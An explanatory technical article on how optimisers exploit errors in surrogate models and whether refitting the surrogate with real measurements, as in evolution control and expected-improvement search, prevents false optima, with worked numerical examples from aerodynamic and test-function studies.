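# Whether correcting a surrogate model with real measurements stops optimisers exploiting its errors

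## Surrogate models, their errors and what it means to correct them

A surrogate model quickly predicts a quantity that would take too much time or money to measure for every candidate. Engineers use surrogates to search for wing and car shapes, and chemists use them to search for molecules. Developers of AI systems train them against reward models, which are surrogates for human judgement. An optimiser carries out the search by proposing candidates and keeping those that score well. Every surrogate has errors, and a search for high scores tends to end at candidates that the surrogate scores too highly. One common remedy is to measure some of the candidates the search finds, refit the surrogate to the results and search again. How far this protects the search depends on which candidates one measures and how much each measurement changes the model's other predictions.

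### A car body and a wing

When a car maker designs a body for low air resistance, or drag, the true objective is the drag of the finished car on the road. Nobody can measure that for a shape that exists only on a screen, so engineers work with approximations. Jin, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005), lists the usual ones for a turbine blade, from most to least accurate: a wind-tunnel experiment; computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which simulates the airflow numerically; CFD with simplified physics; and a formula or neural network fitted to earlier results. A real measurement is an evaluation by the true objective or by the best stand-in available. In most published aerodynamic work, that stand-in is CFD, which has errors of its own.

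Surrogates are useful because they need far less computing time than simulations. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, reports about 90 processor-hours for one CFD run on a passenger car and about 0.02 for one surrogate call. An optimiser can therefore try some 4,500 shapes in the computing time of a single simulation. Every optimiser they ran on the car surrogate returned a body with very low predicted drag, but the bodies were visibly unrealistic, with drooping rears. Fazliani and colleagues interpret this as likely exploitation, meaning that the optimisers selected shapes because the surrogate overrated them. Exploitation requires no intent, since it can happen whenever a program compares predicted scores and keeps the best one.

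The benchmark has no CFD set-up for cars, so the real drag of those bodies is unknown, but there are figures for wings. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) let optimisers and AI agents design wings for a high ratio of lift to drag, using a surrogate that takes about a second per wing and CFD that takes about 30 core-hours. In one run an agent picked a wing with a predicted ratio of 18.30, and CFD gave 16.04. When higher scores are better, the exploitation gap is the surrogate's score for the chosen candidate minus the candidate's true score, which here was 2.26. The agent's next wing had a higher predicted ratio, 19.08, but a lower CFD ratio, 15.74, so the gap grew to 3.34.

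An optimiser that follows such scores converges on a false optimum, which is an optimum of the surrogate but not of the true objective. Jin illustrated this with a smooth curve fitted through a few sample points. Between two of the points, the fitted curve dips where the true curve does not, and a search for the minimum settles in the dip. He thought this outcome very likely when an evolutionary algorithm relies on the surrogate alone, a setup he described as very common.

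Offline optimisation searches on a fixed surrogate, which is fitted once before the search and never updated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, call it a "zero-round" version of active learning, the practice of choosing new data points as one goes. Without new data, the main defence against the surrogate's errors is to keep the search close to designs already in the data. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Design-Bench* that the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond it, so a rule strict enough to exclude the false optima is likely to exclude good designs too.

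### Why a model that is accurate on average still misleads a search

A candidate's predicted score is *s* = *y* + *ε*, where *y* is its true score and *ε* is the surrogate's error. If the errors average zero, a candidate drawn at random has an expected error of zero. But an optimiser keeps the candidate with the largest *s*, and a large *s* can come from a large *y* or a large *ε*, so the winner's error is positive on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrates it with three options that are all worth exactly zero, each with an unbiased estimate whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

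Screening more candidates widens the gap between the chosen candidate's predicted and true values, but slowly. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that when the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gap grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number screened. If the errors have a standard deviation of one, the expected gap is about 3.2 for a thousand candidates and about 4.9 for a million.

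Standard measures of accuracy are poor at detecting errors that an optimiser can exploit. Ma and Zhao build a pool in which half the candidates have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. Their surrogate scores every candidate correctly except one with a value of 0, which it scores slightly above 1. With a thousand candidates and a score of 1.1 for that one, the surrogate explains more than 99.5 per cent of the variance in true values (an R² above 0.995), yet the optimiser always picks the candidate it misjudged.

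Real surrogates add a further difficulty because their errors are larger in some regions than in others. A search tends to move away from the data, into regions where a fitted model is least constrained. In *ShapeBench*, the airfoil surrogate's mean drag error was as low as 0.37 per cent in ordinary flow, measured against a conventional airfoil code. When the optimisers maximised the ratio of lift to drag, the error in that ratio was about 9 per cent for the best design they found and about 18 per cent for some designs along the way. Part of this error comes from dividing one prediction by another, which magnifies small errors. Fazliani and colleagues attribute the rest to designs at the edge of the surrogate's reliable range.

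Optimisers do not always exploit a surrogate's errors. Ma and Zhao trained two linear surrogates by the same recipe on the same kind of data, and each overrated about a quarter of the candidates by more than a set tolerance. They then repeatedly picked the top-rated candidate out of a thousand. The pick was never overrated by that much with one surrogate and always was with the other. The result depended on whether the errors were at the top of the ranking, which the average error rate does not measure.

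### The correction loop

A correction loop repeatedly searches, measures and refits instead of keeping the model fixed. Published methods differ in how they carry out nearly every step.

1. Search on the current surrogate. Someone has to decide how long the optimiser runs before anyone checks it. One method in *WingBench* used up all 4,096 of its surrogate evaluations before the first CFD run; another stopped for a CFD run after every 128.
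2. Choose what to measure. Jin contrasts measuring the candidates that the model rates best with measuring a random selection. Kim and colleagues describe a third policy, common in active learning, which favours candidates with both a high prediction and a large uncertainty.
3. Measure. Here the decisions are which instrument to use, how often to repeat, and what to do when no result comes back. In *WingBench* 4,009 of 6,629 CFD requests returned no score, most of them because the software could not build a usable mesh around the wing. Where measurements are noisy, the best measured result is itself a little flattering, and *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends measuring the final choice afresh.
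4. Refit. The decision that matters most is how widely one measurement alters the other predictions. Yang and colleagues leave their neural surrogate as it is and fit a small regression to the ratio between CFD score and surrogate score, with the wing's 38 shape variables and the surrogate's own prediction as inputs. They then multiply each prediction by the fitted ratio, so a disappointing result for one wing also lowers the scores of wings that resemble it.
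5. Search again, or stop. The optimiser can carry on from where it stood or restart from scratch on the new surrogate. The rhythm can be fixed in advance or can follow the model's recent accuracy; Jin notes that a fixed interval can set the search oscillating when model errors are large.

*WingBench* suggests that most of the benefit of correcting a surrogate is lost if the optimiser does not search again afterwards. Yang and colleagues ran three versions of CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, with 32 CFD simulations each. The first ignored the CFD results. The second refitted its corrections after each simulation, but could use them only to reorder 64 wings it had already found. The third refitted its corrections and continued searching. At the middle of three lift settings, the first two versions each ended with a wing that CFD could score in four runs out of ten, while the third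 did so in all ten. When the first two did succeed, their wings were marginally better (a mean ratio of 33.2 against 33.0). The comparison is limited because each version had only ten runs, the surrogate evaluations were made in a different order, and the benefit came mainly from avoiding wings that CFD could not evaluate at all.

### A thousand worthless candidates

A simplified case shows what refitting contributes. A thousand candidates all have a true value of 0, and the surrogate's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The candidates are measured without noise, in order from the highest prediction to the lowest.

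Suppose first that the errors are independent. The highest prediction averages about 3.2. Measuring that candidate corrects its prediction to 0 but leaves the other 999 unchanged, so the next-highest candidate, overrated by almost as much, takes its place. After a hundred measurements, a tenth of the pool, the highest remaining prediction is still about 1.3. It falls to 0 only after about five hundred.

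Now suppose the candidates fall into 20 groups of 50 and all members of a group have the same error. The top prediction starts lower, at about 1.9, because there are only 20 independent errors to choose among. One measurement reveals the error of a whole group, and a refit that accounts for the groups corrects all 50 members at once, so 20 measurements, one from each group, remove every error in the pool.

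| Measurements made | Best remaining prediction, independent errors | Best remaining prediction, errors shared in 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0 |

A correction therefore helps in proportion to how far it generalises. Ma and Zhao state in general terms that when candidates have no structure in common, each needs its own evidence, and no surrogate can reduce the total needed. When errors are correlated, a smaller "effective candidate count" replaces the number of candidates, here 20 instead of 1,000. The refit also has to apply corrections to the right candidates. A surrogate that ignored the groups would not benefit from them, and one that grouped unlike candidates together would make correct predictions wrong.

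Equal true values make this a harsh case. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the ranking then depends more on real differences.

How far corrections generalise also affects which candidates to measure. Measuring those the model rates highest is an efficient way to remove individual errors, but can be a poor way to train the model on the problem as a whole. Ma and Zhao took perfect predictions, inflated some of them, and then restored the true values one candidate at a time, without refitting. Starting from the highest predictions, they needed between 50 and 530 corrections before the model's selections were reliable again. Correcting at random had not achieved this in any case after 6,400. When they used measurements to train a surrogate, however, uniform sampling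 worked better. On a difficult synthetic problem, labelling only the candidates that the model rated highest took 1,800 labels to reach a standard of reliability that uniform sampling reached with 600, because the labels were concentrated in one region and competing regions went unmeasured.

### Two tests

The claim that correction "works" can mean two things, and each needs its own test. Correction passes the score test if the model's score for the chosen solution comes to match the true score, which closes the exploitation gap. It passes the solution test if the chosen solution becomes good by the true objective.

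Measuring every candidate before accepting it is enough to pass the score test. If the measurement is sound, the reported score is correct, however bad the surrogate. The solution test is harder to pass. Suppose the thousand worthless candidates are joined by one with a true value of 1, which the surrogate predicts exactly. With independent errors, about 159 worthless candidates have predictions above 1, so someone with a budget of a hundred measurements will probably never reach the good one. They would finish with a worthless candidate and a correct score of 0, which passes the score test but fails the solution test. With errors shared in groups, about three groups have predictions above 1, and the good candidate comes up at roughly the fourth measurement.

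Ma and Zhao found the same split with real data. They computed the true scores of 1,152 settings of a machine-learning program, then searched those settings using a surrogate trained only on the worse half. When they relied on the surrogate alone, the setting they chose had a predicted score of 0.43 but a true score of 0.34. When they accepted only settings that they had measured, the reported scores were right. But they still used the poor surrogate to choose what to measure, and for most of a budget of 340 measurements the search did worse than picking settings at random.

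A search can also pass the solution test while failing the score test. In another *WingBench* run, an agent's first wing had a predicted ratio of 32.76 and a CFD score of 32.06, and its second had a predicted ratio of 35.70 and a CFD score of 33.15. The second wing was better, even though the gap between prediction and CFD score had more than tripled. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the curse in decisions generally as an over-optimistic estimate of the chosen option, which may still be the best one available.

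The natural baseline for the solution test is the solution that a fixed model yields on the same task. A correction loop also collects data that the fixed model never had, so it might produce a better solution merely because it has more data. In the fairest comparison, both use the same number of real measurements, and only the loop's measurement points are chosen as the optimisation proceeds.

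## An evolution strategy guided by a neural network

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tried fixed and corrected surrogates on two mathematical functions whose lowest points are known. Both tests are easy to apply to such functions, because anyone can compute the final solution's true score and compare it with the best possible one. They found that an evolutionary search converges wrongly when its surrogate has false optima, and they proposed mixing true evaluations into the search to prevent this. *Approximate Fitness Functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2006), a patent on the method, describes the experiments and their results.

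### The search and its test functions

An evolution strategy is an optimiser for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers, such as the coordinates that define a turbine blade. In each generation it copies a few parents, adds normally distributed random changes to the copies, scores these offspring and keeps the best as the next parents. A (3,12) strategy has three parents and twelve offspring, and it picks the new parents from the offspring alone. Since the old parents are discarded every generation, a candidate cannot remain a parent because of a single wrong score. However, if the surrogate also overrates similar candidates, its descendants can be selected in its place.

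Lower scores are better on both test functions, so here the surrogate overrates a candidate when it predicts too low a value. For *n* variables, the Ackley function is

*f*(*x*) = 20 + *e* − 20 exp(−0.2 √(Σ*xᵢ*²/*n*)) − exp(Σcos(2π*xᵢ*)/*n*).

It has the shape of a wide funnel whose walls are covered in small dips, and its minimum is 0, where every variable is 0. The Rosenbrock function is

*f*(*x*) = Σ[100(*xᵢ*₊₁ − *xᵢ*²)² + (*xᵢ* − 1)²].

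Its minimum, also 0, is at the point where every variable is 1, on the floor of a long curved valley. A search reaches the valley quickly but has trouble finding the lowest point in it. The function's values range from 0 into the thousands, which makes it harder for a neural network to fit.

### What the fixed network did

Jin and Sendhoff began with the two-variable Ackley function. They ran the evolution strategy once on the true function, collected 600 points from that run, and used them to train a network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes. They wanted to imitate an engineer whose only data come from an earlier optimisation. Such data are unevenly spread, because a search visits some regions often and others hardly at all. The trained network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and the strategy converged there when it searched on the network. The Ackley formula gives a true value of about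 8.8 at that point.

The Rosenbrock network, trained on 150 points from one run, was misleading in a different way. It flattened one side of the function almost completely, and its lowest point lay where the true value is very large. A search on this network would therefore return a very poor solution with an excellent predicted score, failing both tests.

One remedy is to collect more data before the search begins. When Jin and Sendhoff added 150 random samples to each training set, the false minima disappeared and the strategy found a near-optimal point on both functions. They then repeated this with 12 variables, adding 450 random samples to 1,000 training points. The networks fitted their training data well, but the search converged to the wrong point on both functions.

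The samples cover the space far more sparsely in 12 dimensions than in two. In two dimensions, 150 points are enough for a grid of about 12 by 12. In 12 dimensions, a grid that fine would need about 9 trillion points, and 450 points are too few for even two positions per variable. Jin and Sendhoff chose 450 deliberately, reasoning that real applications never supply enough data. Their result shows that a modest number of extra samples, enough to repair a two-dimensional model, can leave false optima in a larger space. It does not prove that random sampling must fail in 12 dimensions.

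### Measuring some of the offspring

Evolution control means using the true function for some evaluations during an evolutionary search and the surrogate for the rest. In individual-based control, some of the offspring in each generation receive a true evaluation. Jin and Sendhoff tried choosing these offspring at random and choosing those that the network rated best. They varied the number measured from 1 to 11 out of 12 and averaged each result over ten runs. They also tried retraining the network on the new measurements during the search.

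The table gives the smallest number of offspring per generation that met each standard on the 12-variable functions.

| Function and procedure | Reported score correct | Solution near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley, random choice, no retraining | not given separately | 9 |
| Ackley, best-rated, no retraining | about 5 | 8 |
| Ackley, with retraining | 2 | about 6 |
| Rosenbrock, no retraining | 6 | 6 |
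| Rosenbrock, with retraining | not given | 5 |

Jin and Sendhoff do not say which way of choosing offspring produced the 5 and the 8 in the second row. The figures must belong to the best-rated choice, because with random choice the search did not converge correctly until 9 offspring were measured. Jin and Rasheed (2005) support this reading in their tutorial slides, *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, where they report that on the 12-variable Ackley function the best-rated choice was more efficient than the random one and required true evaluations for about half the offspring. Jin and Sendhoff also do not say which choice they used for the last three rows, but it was probably the best-rated one.

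Choosing which offspring to measure at random does badly because it often misses those with the best predicted scores. When five of the twelve offspring are measured, the chance of including the one the network ranks first is 42 per cent, and the chance of including all of its top three is under 5 per cent. With nine measurements, these chances rise to 75 and 38 per cent. Any of the top three left unmeasured can become a parent on its predicted score alone.

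Measuring only the three best-rated offspring is not enough, even though the strategy needs only three parents. Suppose all twelve offspring lie in a false minimum, with predictions between 1 and 2 and true values near 9. Measuring the five best-rated offspring replaces their predictions with values near 9. The strategy then takes its three parents from the seven unmeasured offspring, whose predictions are still below 2, and the search stays in the false minimum. Retraining the network on the five measurements makes its predictions for the next generation in that region less optimistic.

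On the Ackley function, retraining helped more with the score test than with the solution test. It reduced the number of measurements needed per generation from about five to two for a correct reported score, but only from eight to about six for a near-optimal solution. With two to five measurements per generation, the retrained search could therefore report a correct score for a solution that was not near-optimal. Retraining probably helped less with the solution test because the network has to rank offspring correctly throughout the search, including those nobody measures, to lead it to a good solution, whereas reporting the right score only requires accuracy where the search ends up.

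Jin and Rasheed describe a measure of surrogate quality that captures this second requirement. It awards points for each of the truly best offspring that the surrogate would also select. With twelve offspring and three parents, the best earns 11 points, the second 10 and the third 9, so a perfect selection earns 30 and a random one averages 7.5. A network that predicted every value exactly 8 too high would still select the right parents and earn 30, so it would pass the solution test despite failing the score test.

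The corrected searches used true evaluations that the search with the fixed network never had. Jin and Sendhoff do not give the length of these runs, so it is unclear whether the total numbers of true evaluations were comparable. At two per generation, a search would use 450 true evaluations in 225 generations. Correction also takes many true evaluations. If six of every twelve offspring need one, the surrogate saves only half the evaluations in each generation, and that saving disappears if the search needs twice as many generations.

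### Measuring whole generations

Generation-based control measures every offspring with the true function in some generations and none in the others. Jin and Sendhoff write *η* for the number of measured generations in a cycle of *λ* generations, although *λ* usually means the number of offspring in evolution strategies. They prefer generation-based control when several computers can run simulations in parallel. With twelve processors, measuring six offspring in each of ten generations takes ten rounds of simulation, while measuring all twelve in five of the ten generations takes five. Both schedules use 60 simulations, but the first leaves six processors idle in every round.

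The simplest schedules take real measurements at fixed intervals, or only after the search has converged on the surrogate. Jin cites earlier work using the second schedule, in which large model errors caused strong oscillation. Without measurements, the search can settle in a false optimum far from the data. When refitting the surrogate to new measurements removes that optimum, the new surrogate's lowest point may be somewhere quite different, so the search moves to another false optimum and the true scores rise and fall along the way.

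A second failure comes from a study on NK landscapes, which are artificial problems with adjustable ruggedness. A candidate has *N* components, and each component's contribution to the score depends on its own state and the states of *K* others. When *K* is 0, changing one component alters only its own contribution, so similar candidates have similar scores. When *K* is *N* − 1, changing one component alters every contribution, so similar candidates have unrelated scores.

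In Jin and Sendhoff's account of the study, the researchers trained a neural network on some initial samples and used it to evolve candidates. Every 50 generations, they measured the fittest candidate in the population, replaced the lowest-scoring candidate in the training set with it, and retrained the network. On complex landscapes, the network still misdirected the search.

This search did have a correction loop, so refitting alone is not enough. One measurement in 50 generations is very few. With twelve offspring per generation, it would be one candidate in 600. Ruggedness makes this worse because each measurement corrects fewer of the other predictions. The replacement rule may also have done harm. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring example each time, which removed evidence about where bad candidates lie. A network needs that evidence to avoid overrating them. The study, as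 Jin and Sendhoff report it, does not separate these causes.

### Letting recent errors set the schedule

Jin and Sendhoff's alternative is to measure more often when the network has recently been wrong. At the end of each cycle they compare its predictions with the true scores of the offspring measured in that cycle, which gives an error estimate *E*. The number of measured generations in the next cycle is then

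*η*(next) = *η*(min) + [(*E*/*E*(max)) × (*η*(max) − *η*(min))],

where *E*(max) is the largest error they allow and the square brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The minimum is usually 1, so that every cycle yields some evidence about the network's accuracy.

Suppose each cycle has ten generations of twelve offspring, and the search can measure between 1 and 9 of those generations. In the first cycle it measures five generations and finds an error of 70 per cent of the allowed maximum. Multiplying 0.7 by 8, the difference between the maximum and minimum number of measured generations, gives 5.6, which rounds down to 5. Adding the minimum of 1 gives 6 measured generations for the second cycle.

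| Cycle | Generations measured | True evaluations | Error, as a share of the maximum | Setting for the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 72 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 96 | – | – |

In the second cycle the retrained network predicts well, and the rule cuts the measurements to two generations. During the third cycle the search moves into a region outside the network's training data. The rule increases the measurements only in the fourth cycle, after eight generations of selection based on poor predictions. Jin and Sendhoff advise against long cycles for this reason.

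The rule has the advantage of checking the network where the search currently is. The network can be very inaccurate in a distant region without doing any harm, and its accuracy over the whole space is very difficult to estimate. If the search is in a false minimum, the true scores measured there will differ sharply from the predictions, and the number of measurements will rise.

But the size of the error is an imperfect guide to the harm it does. The network that predicts every value 8 too high would select the same parents as real measurements, yet the rule would require frequent measurement. The rule could also cut measurement to the minimum when a network with small errors ranks nearly equal offspring in the wrong order. Jin and Sendhoff's own advice that *η* should generally exceed half of *λ* when the surrogate has false global minima is in some tension with the rule, because the adaptive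 schedule can set *η* well below that level after a single accurate cycle.

Their retraining method also concentrates on the neighbourhood of the search. The evolution strategy keeps a covariance matrix, which describes how far away and in which directions it is likely to place its next offspring. Jin and Sendhoff weight each new training point by the corresponding normal distribution, scaled so that the largest weight is 1, and drop points whose weight falls below a threshold. Compared with a point at the centre of the distribution, a point two standard deviations away has a weight of about 0.14, and a point three away has about 0.01. The limited training time therefore goes mostly to the region the search is about to enter. Training does little to keep the network accurate in regions the search has left, which could matter if the search turns back. Jin and Rasheed describe another method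 that trains on both the nearest points and the most recently measured ones, to keep the model from getting stuck.

Ten runs of generation-based control with weighted retraining used between 852 and 1,164 true evaluations, with an average of 948. Their final scores ranged from 16.7 to 56.8, and the run with the most evaluations scored 56.8. Jin and Sendhoff do not name the test problem in their table of these runs, but this was the worst score if lower is better, as in their other problems. A rule that calls for more true evaluations when the surrogate is performing badly might produce this pattern, since the extra evaluations are then partly a result of that poor performance.

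### A turbine blade

Jin and Sendhoff also applied the adaptive method to the cross-section of a turbine blade. They wanted to reduce pressure loss across the blade while keeping the outflow angle close to a set value, and they trained one network for each quantity. A flow simulation supplied the true evaluations. The search ran for 185 generations and called the simulation 874 times, about as many calls as 73 generations would need without a surrogate.

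They then ran the strategy for those 73 generations on the simulation alone. The search with networks ended with a pressure loss of 0.110 and an outflow angle of 69.52, compared with 0.113 and 69.51 without them. Jin and Sendhoff call the results comparable. They estimate that the networks saved over 30 per cent of the computing time, because the search with networks had converged after about 120 generations.

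This comparison is fairer than those on the test functions in one respect, because both searches had the same number of simulations. It suggests that a corrected surrogate can save some computing time without making the blade worse. But they report only one run of each search, started both from an existing blade, and did not search on a fixed network, so the result is no evidence that correction made the surrogate safer. Jin and Sendhoff's experiments do not establish the claim in their patent that adaptive control can "guarantee" correct convergence, and in 2005 Jin and Rasheed wrote that a theory of how evolutionary algorithms behave on surrogates was still missing.

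### Which candidates to measure, and how often

Later work went beyond measuring random or best-rated offspring, and Jin and Rasheed list three other ways to choose. The first is to divide the population into clusters and measure one offspring from each, either the one nearest the centre or the one the surrogate rates best. The second is to measure the offspring whose predictions are most uncertain. The third is to combine the predicted score with its uncertainty, as in expected improvement, to find offspring that might be very good. Jin describes an earlier study in which adjusting predictions for their uncertainty drew the search into unexplored regions and led to better results, especially when the true function had many optima.

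Uncertainty can also determine when a prediction is good enough to use. Jin and Rasheed describe an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task, whose members tended to disagree widely where the ensemble's error was large. The search accepts a prediction only if the disagreement is below a threshold. This does not help when the networks all make the same mistake.

Pre-selection gives the surrogate a more limited role. The strategy produces more offspring than it needs, say 36, and the surrogate picks 12 of them. The strategy then measures the true fitness of all 12 before choosing its three parents. An overrated candidate can waste a measurement, but it cannot become a parent on a false score. The surrogate can still discard good offspring before they are measured. *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (Gräning, Jin and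 Sendhoff, 2005) compared four individual-based methods on three test functions, and pre-selection seemed the most stable.

Pre-selection requires a full set of true evaluations in every generation, so it saves effort only if better offspring reduce the number of generations. Jin similarly notes that researchers believe using surrogates only to guide the creation of candidates lowers the risk of misdirection, but that the saving may be small.

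The proportion of candidates that must be measured varies widely between problems. Jin and Sendhoff's 2002 experiments needed true evaluations for about half the offspring, while the 2026 *WingBench* search that kept refitting its corrections found usable wings after measuring less than 1 per cent of its candidates. The surrogates may explain the difference, since the wing search started from a model trained for the purpose, whereas the 2002 experiments deliberately started from a small network with sparse, uneven data.

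Ma and Zhao's better results with uniform sampling show that the advice to measure the best-rated candidates also has limits. In the evolution strategy, the best-rated offspring are the most likely to become parents, so measuring them improves the next selection, and the network has to be accurate only near a small, moving population. Ma and Zhao needed a surrogate that could select reliably from a whole pool of candidates, including regions not represented by the candidates it currently rated highest.

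## Refitting a response surface at its own minimum

In Jin and Sendhoff's experiments, an offspring could become a parent based on a predicted score that nobody had checked. A simpler loop avoids this by fitting a surface to the measured points, measuring the true function at the surface's lowest point, adding the result to the data and repeating. Although this loop measures every point it selects, Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, applied it to functions of one variable and showed that it can settle at a point that is not even a local minimum, so the function has lower values close by.

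Engineers call a surrogate fitted in this way a response surface. As in the previous section, lower scores are better.

### A quadratic surface

Jones began with a function that has two local minima and measured it at eight points. He fitted a quadratic, the U-shaped curve that comes closest to the points overall without having to pass through any of them. Its minimum was not near either of the function's minima. When he measured the function there and refitted, the curve and its minimum hardly changed. Further rounds brought no improvement.

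The same thing happens with *f*(*x*) = *x*⁴ − 2*x*². Its graph is W-shaped, with minima of −1 at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1 and a local maximum of 0 between them. Suppose the first measurements are at −2, −1.5, 1.5 and 2, which give 8, 0.56, 0.56 and 8.

| Measurements so far | Best-fitting quadratic | Its minimum | Predicted value there | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first four | 4.25*x*² − 9 | *x* = 0 | −9 | 0 |
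| Plus one at 0 | 2.18*x*² − 2.03 | *x* = 0 | −2.03 | 0 |
| Plus another at 0 | 1.92*x*² − 1.14 | *x* = 0 | −1.14 | 0 |

Each refit narrows the gap between the predicted and true values, but the loop keeps sampling the top of the hump, as it would with a fixed surface. Reporting the measured value gives a correct score for a poor solution. The fitted minimum does not move at all here because the measurements are symmetric about 0; in Jones's example it moved a little. In both cases the curve is too simple for the function. A quadratic in one variable has three adjustable coefficients and cannot have two dips, however much data it is fitted to.

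### A surface through every measured point

Jones next used a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that passes through every measured point. A spline can bend in new places as data arrive, and with enough well-spread points it approaches the true function. On the function where the quadratic had failed, the loop located one of the two minima very accurately by the third round, but it never found the other, which was lower.

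On a second function the spline stalled because its lowest point was one that Jones had already measured. The same thing can happen with *f*(*x*) = *x*³ + *x*² − *x* between −1 and 1. Its values at −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 0 and 1, and the curve *x*² passes through all three points. The curve's minimum is at 0, so the next measurement would repeat one already made. But the true function slopes downwards at 0 and reaches its minimum of about −0.19 at *x* = 1/3, where the curve predicts 0.11.

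In this example, the exploitation gap is exactly zero, so the loop passes the score test. It fails the solution test because the surface underrates a better point nearby. Measuring at the surface's minimum is a poor way to find errors like this, because the search moves towards points that look good. For the same reason, it is a good way to find errors that make points look too good.

Jones thought it very unlikely that the minimum would fall exactly on a measured point. Usually it falls slightly to one side, and the new measurement reveals the slope. But a program that stops once the surface's minimum is close enough to a measured point would stop too early here. He suggested measuring a little to the left and right of that point before stopping. In the cubic example, measurements at −0.1 and 0.1 give 0.109 and −0.089, which show that the function is still falling. In Jones's own example,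 the search then converged quickly to the local minimum.

Stopping when a round brings no improvement is no safer. On a third function, Jones's corrected surface overshot the minimum so far that the next measurement was no better than the last, although further rounds would probably have reached the minimum. A fourth function was level at the measured point but had no minimum there. Checking the neighbourhood did not help there either, because the surface and the function had the same slope.

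Finding the lowest point overall is harder still. Jones cites a theorem by Törn and Žilinskas that a method can guarantee finding it for every continuous function only if its measurements eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the search space. A method therefore needs a way to return occasionally to regions it has neglected.

### Measuring where the surface is uncertain

A Gaussian process, which engineers also call kriging, predicts a value and a standard error at each point. It treats the unknown value at any point as a draw from a normal distribution and assumes that values at neighbouring points are strongly correlated. The correlation fades with distance, at a rate that can differ between variables. The fitting procedure chooses these rates and the overall mean and spread to make the measured data as likely as possible.

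At a measured point, the prediction equals the measurement and the standard error is zero. Far from all the data, the prediction returns to the mean and the standard error rises to about *σ*, the function's overall spread. With a single measurement, a known mean and a correlation of exp(−*d*²) at distance *d*, the standard error is 0.14*σ* at a distance of 0.1, 0.63*σ* at 0.5, and almost the full *σ* at 2.

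The search has to weigh low predictions against large standard errors. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, did this with expected improvement, the average amount by which a new measurement would beat the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero. If *f*(min) is the best measured value, *ŷ* the prediction and *s* its standard error, then

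EI = (*f*(min) − *ŷ*) Φ(*u*) + *s* φ(*u*), where *u* = (*f*(min) − *ŷ*)/*s*,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. The formula applies when *s* is above zero. At a measured point *s* is zero and the known value cannot beat the best so far, so the expected improvement is zero.

| Candidate | Standard error | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
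| Already measured | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted to equal the best so far | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Predicted to be 0.1 better | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Predicted to be 0.5 worse | 1.5 | 0.38 |

For the second candidate, *u* is 0 and φ(0) is 0.399, so the expected improvement is 0.5 × 0.399, or about 0.20. The last candidate has the worst prediction of the three unmeasured ones, but it has the highest expected improvement because so little is known about it.

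Expected improvement prevents the spline's kind of stall as long as the standard error is positive at every unmeasured point, because the loop never returns to a point it has already measured. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a surface fitted to five measurements had its minimum at *x* = 2.8, almost exactly at a local minimum of the true function. Refitting at the surface's minimum would only have located that local minimum more precisely. Expected improvement was also highest at 2.8 at first, but after that measurement it was highest at 8.8, in the region where the standard error was large.

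They then tested the method on four standard functions of two to six variables. Each test started from about ten measurements per variable and stopped when the expected improvement fell below 1 per cent of the best value.

| Function | Variables | Measurements when the search stopped | True error at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 28 | 0.2% |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 32 | 0.1% |
| Hartman 3 | 3 | 34 | 1.7% |
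| Hartman 6 | 6 | 84 | 1.9% |

The search stopped slightly early on the last two functions, and Hartman 6 would have needed 121 measurements to come within 1 per cent. Jones and colleagues give two reasons. The standard error is calculated as if the fitted correlation rates were known exactly, which makes it a little too small. The criterion also includes only the gain from one more measurement, although a search could make many. Requiring the search to meet the stopping rule twice in a row cut the two errors to 0.5 and 0.6 per cent.

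Jones reports a proof by Locatelli that, under certain assumptions, the points chosen by expected improvement come arbitrarily close to every point in the space, so the search eventually finds the global minimum of a continuous function. This long-run guarantee gives little assurance to someone who can run only a hundred simulations.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The standard error comes from the same fitted model as the prediction, so one misleading sample can make both wrong. In Jones's simplest example, the measurements of a sine wave all happen to fall on its crests. Every measurement equals 1, so the fitted Gaussian process has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0. It predicts 1 everywhere with no uncertainty, so the expected improvement is zero everywhere and the search stops without measuring a trough.

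Less extreme samples slow the search down. The first few points on one of Jones's functions made it look smooth and almost quadratic, which kept the standard errors very small. Expected improvement found the global minimum, but only after an almost exhaustive search around the best of the early points. Jones also tried measuring where the prediction minus five standard errors was lowest. That rule never returned to the region containing the global minimum, because the standard errors were so underestimated that even multiplying them by five was not enough.

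Jones and colleagues recommend checking the model before trusting it, by leaving out one measurement at a time, predicting it from the others, and seeing whether the true value falls within three standard errors of the prediction. On the Goldstein–Price function, one value was about four standard errors away. After they replaced the function's values with their logarithms, all were within three. The individual predictions were still not very accurate, but the standard errors now reflected that inaccuracy, as the search requires. However, the check would not detect the model's error on the sine wave, because the other crests predict each omitted crest perfectly.

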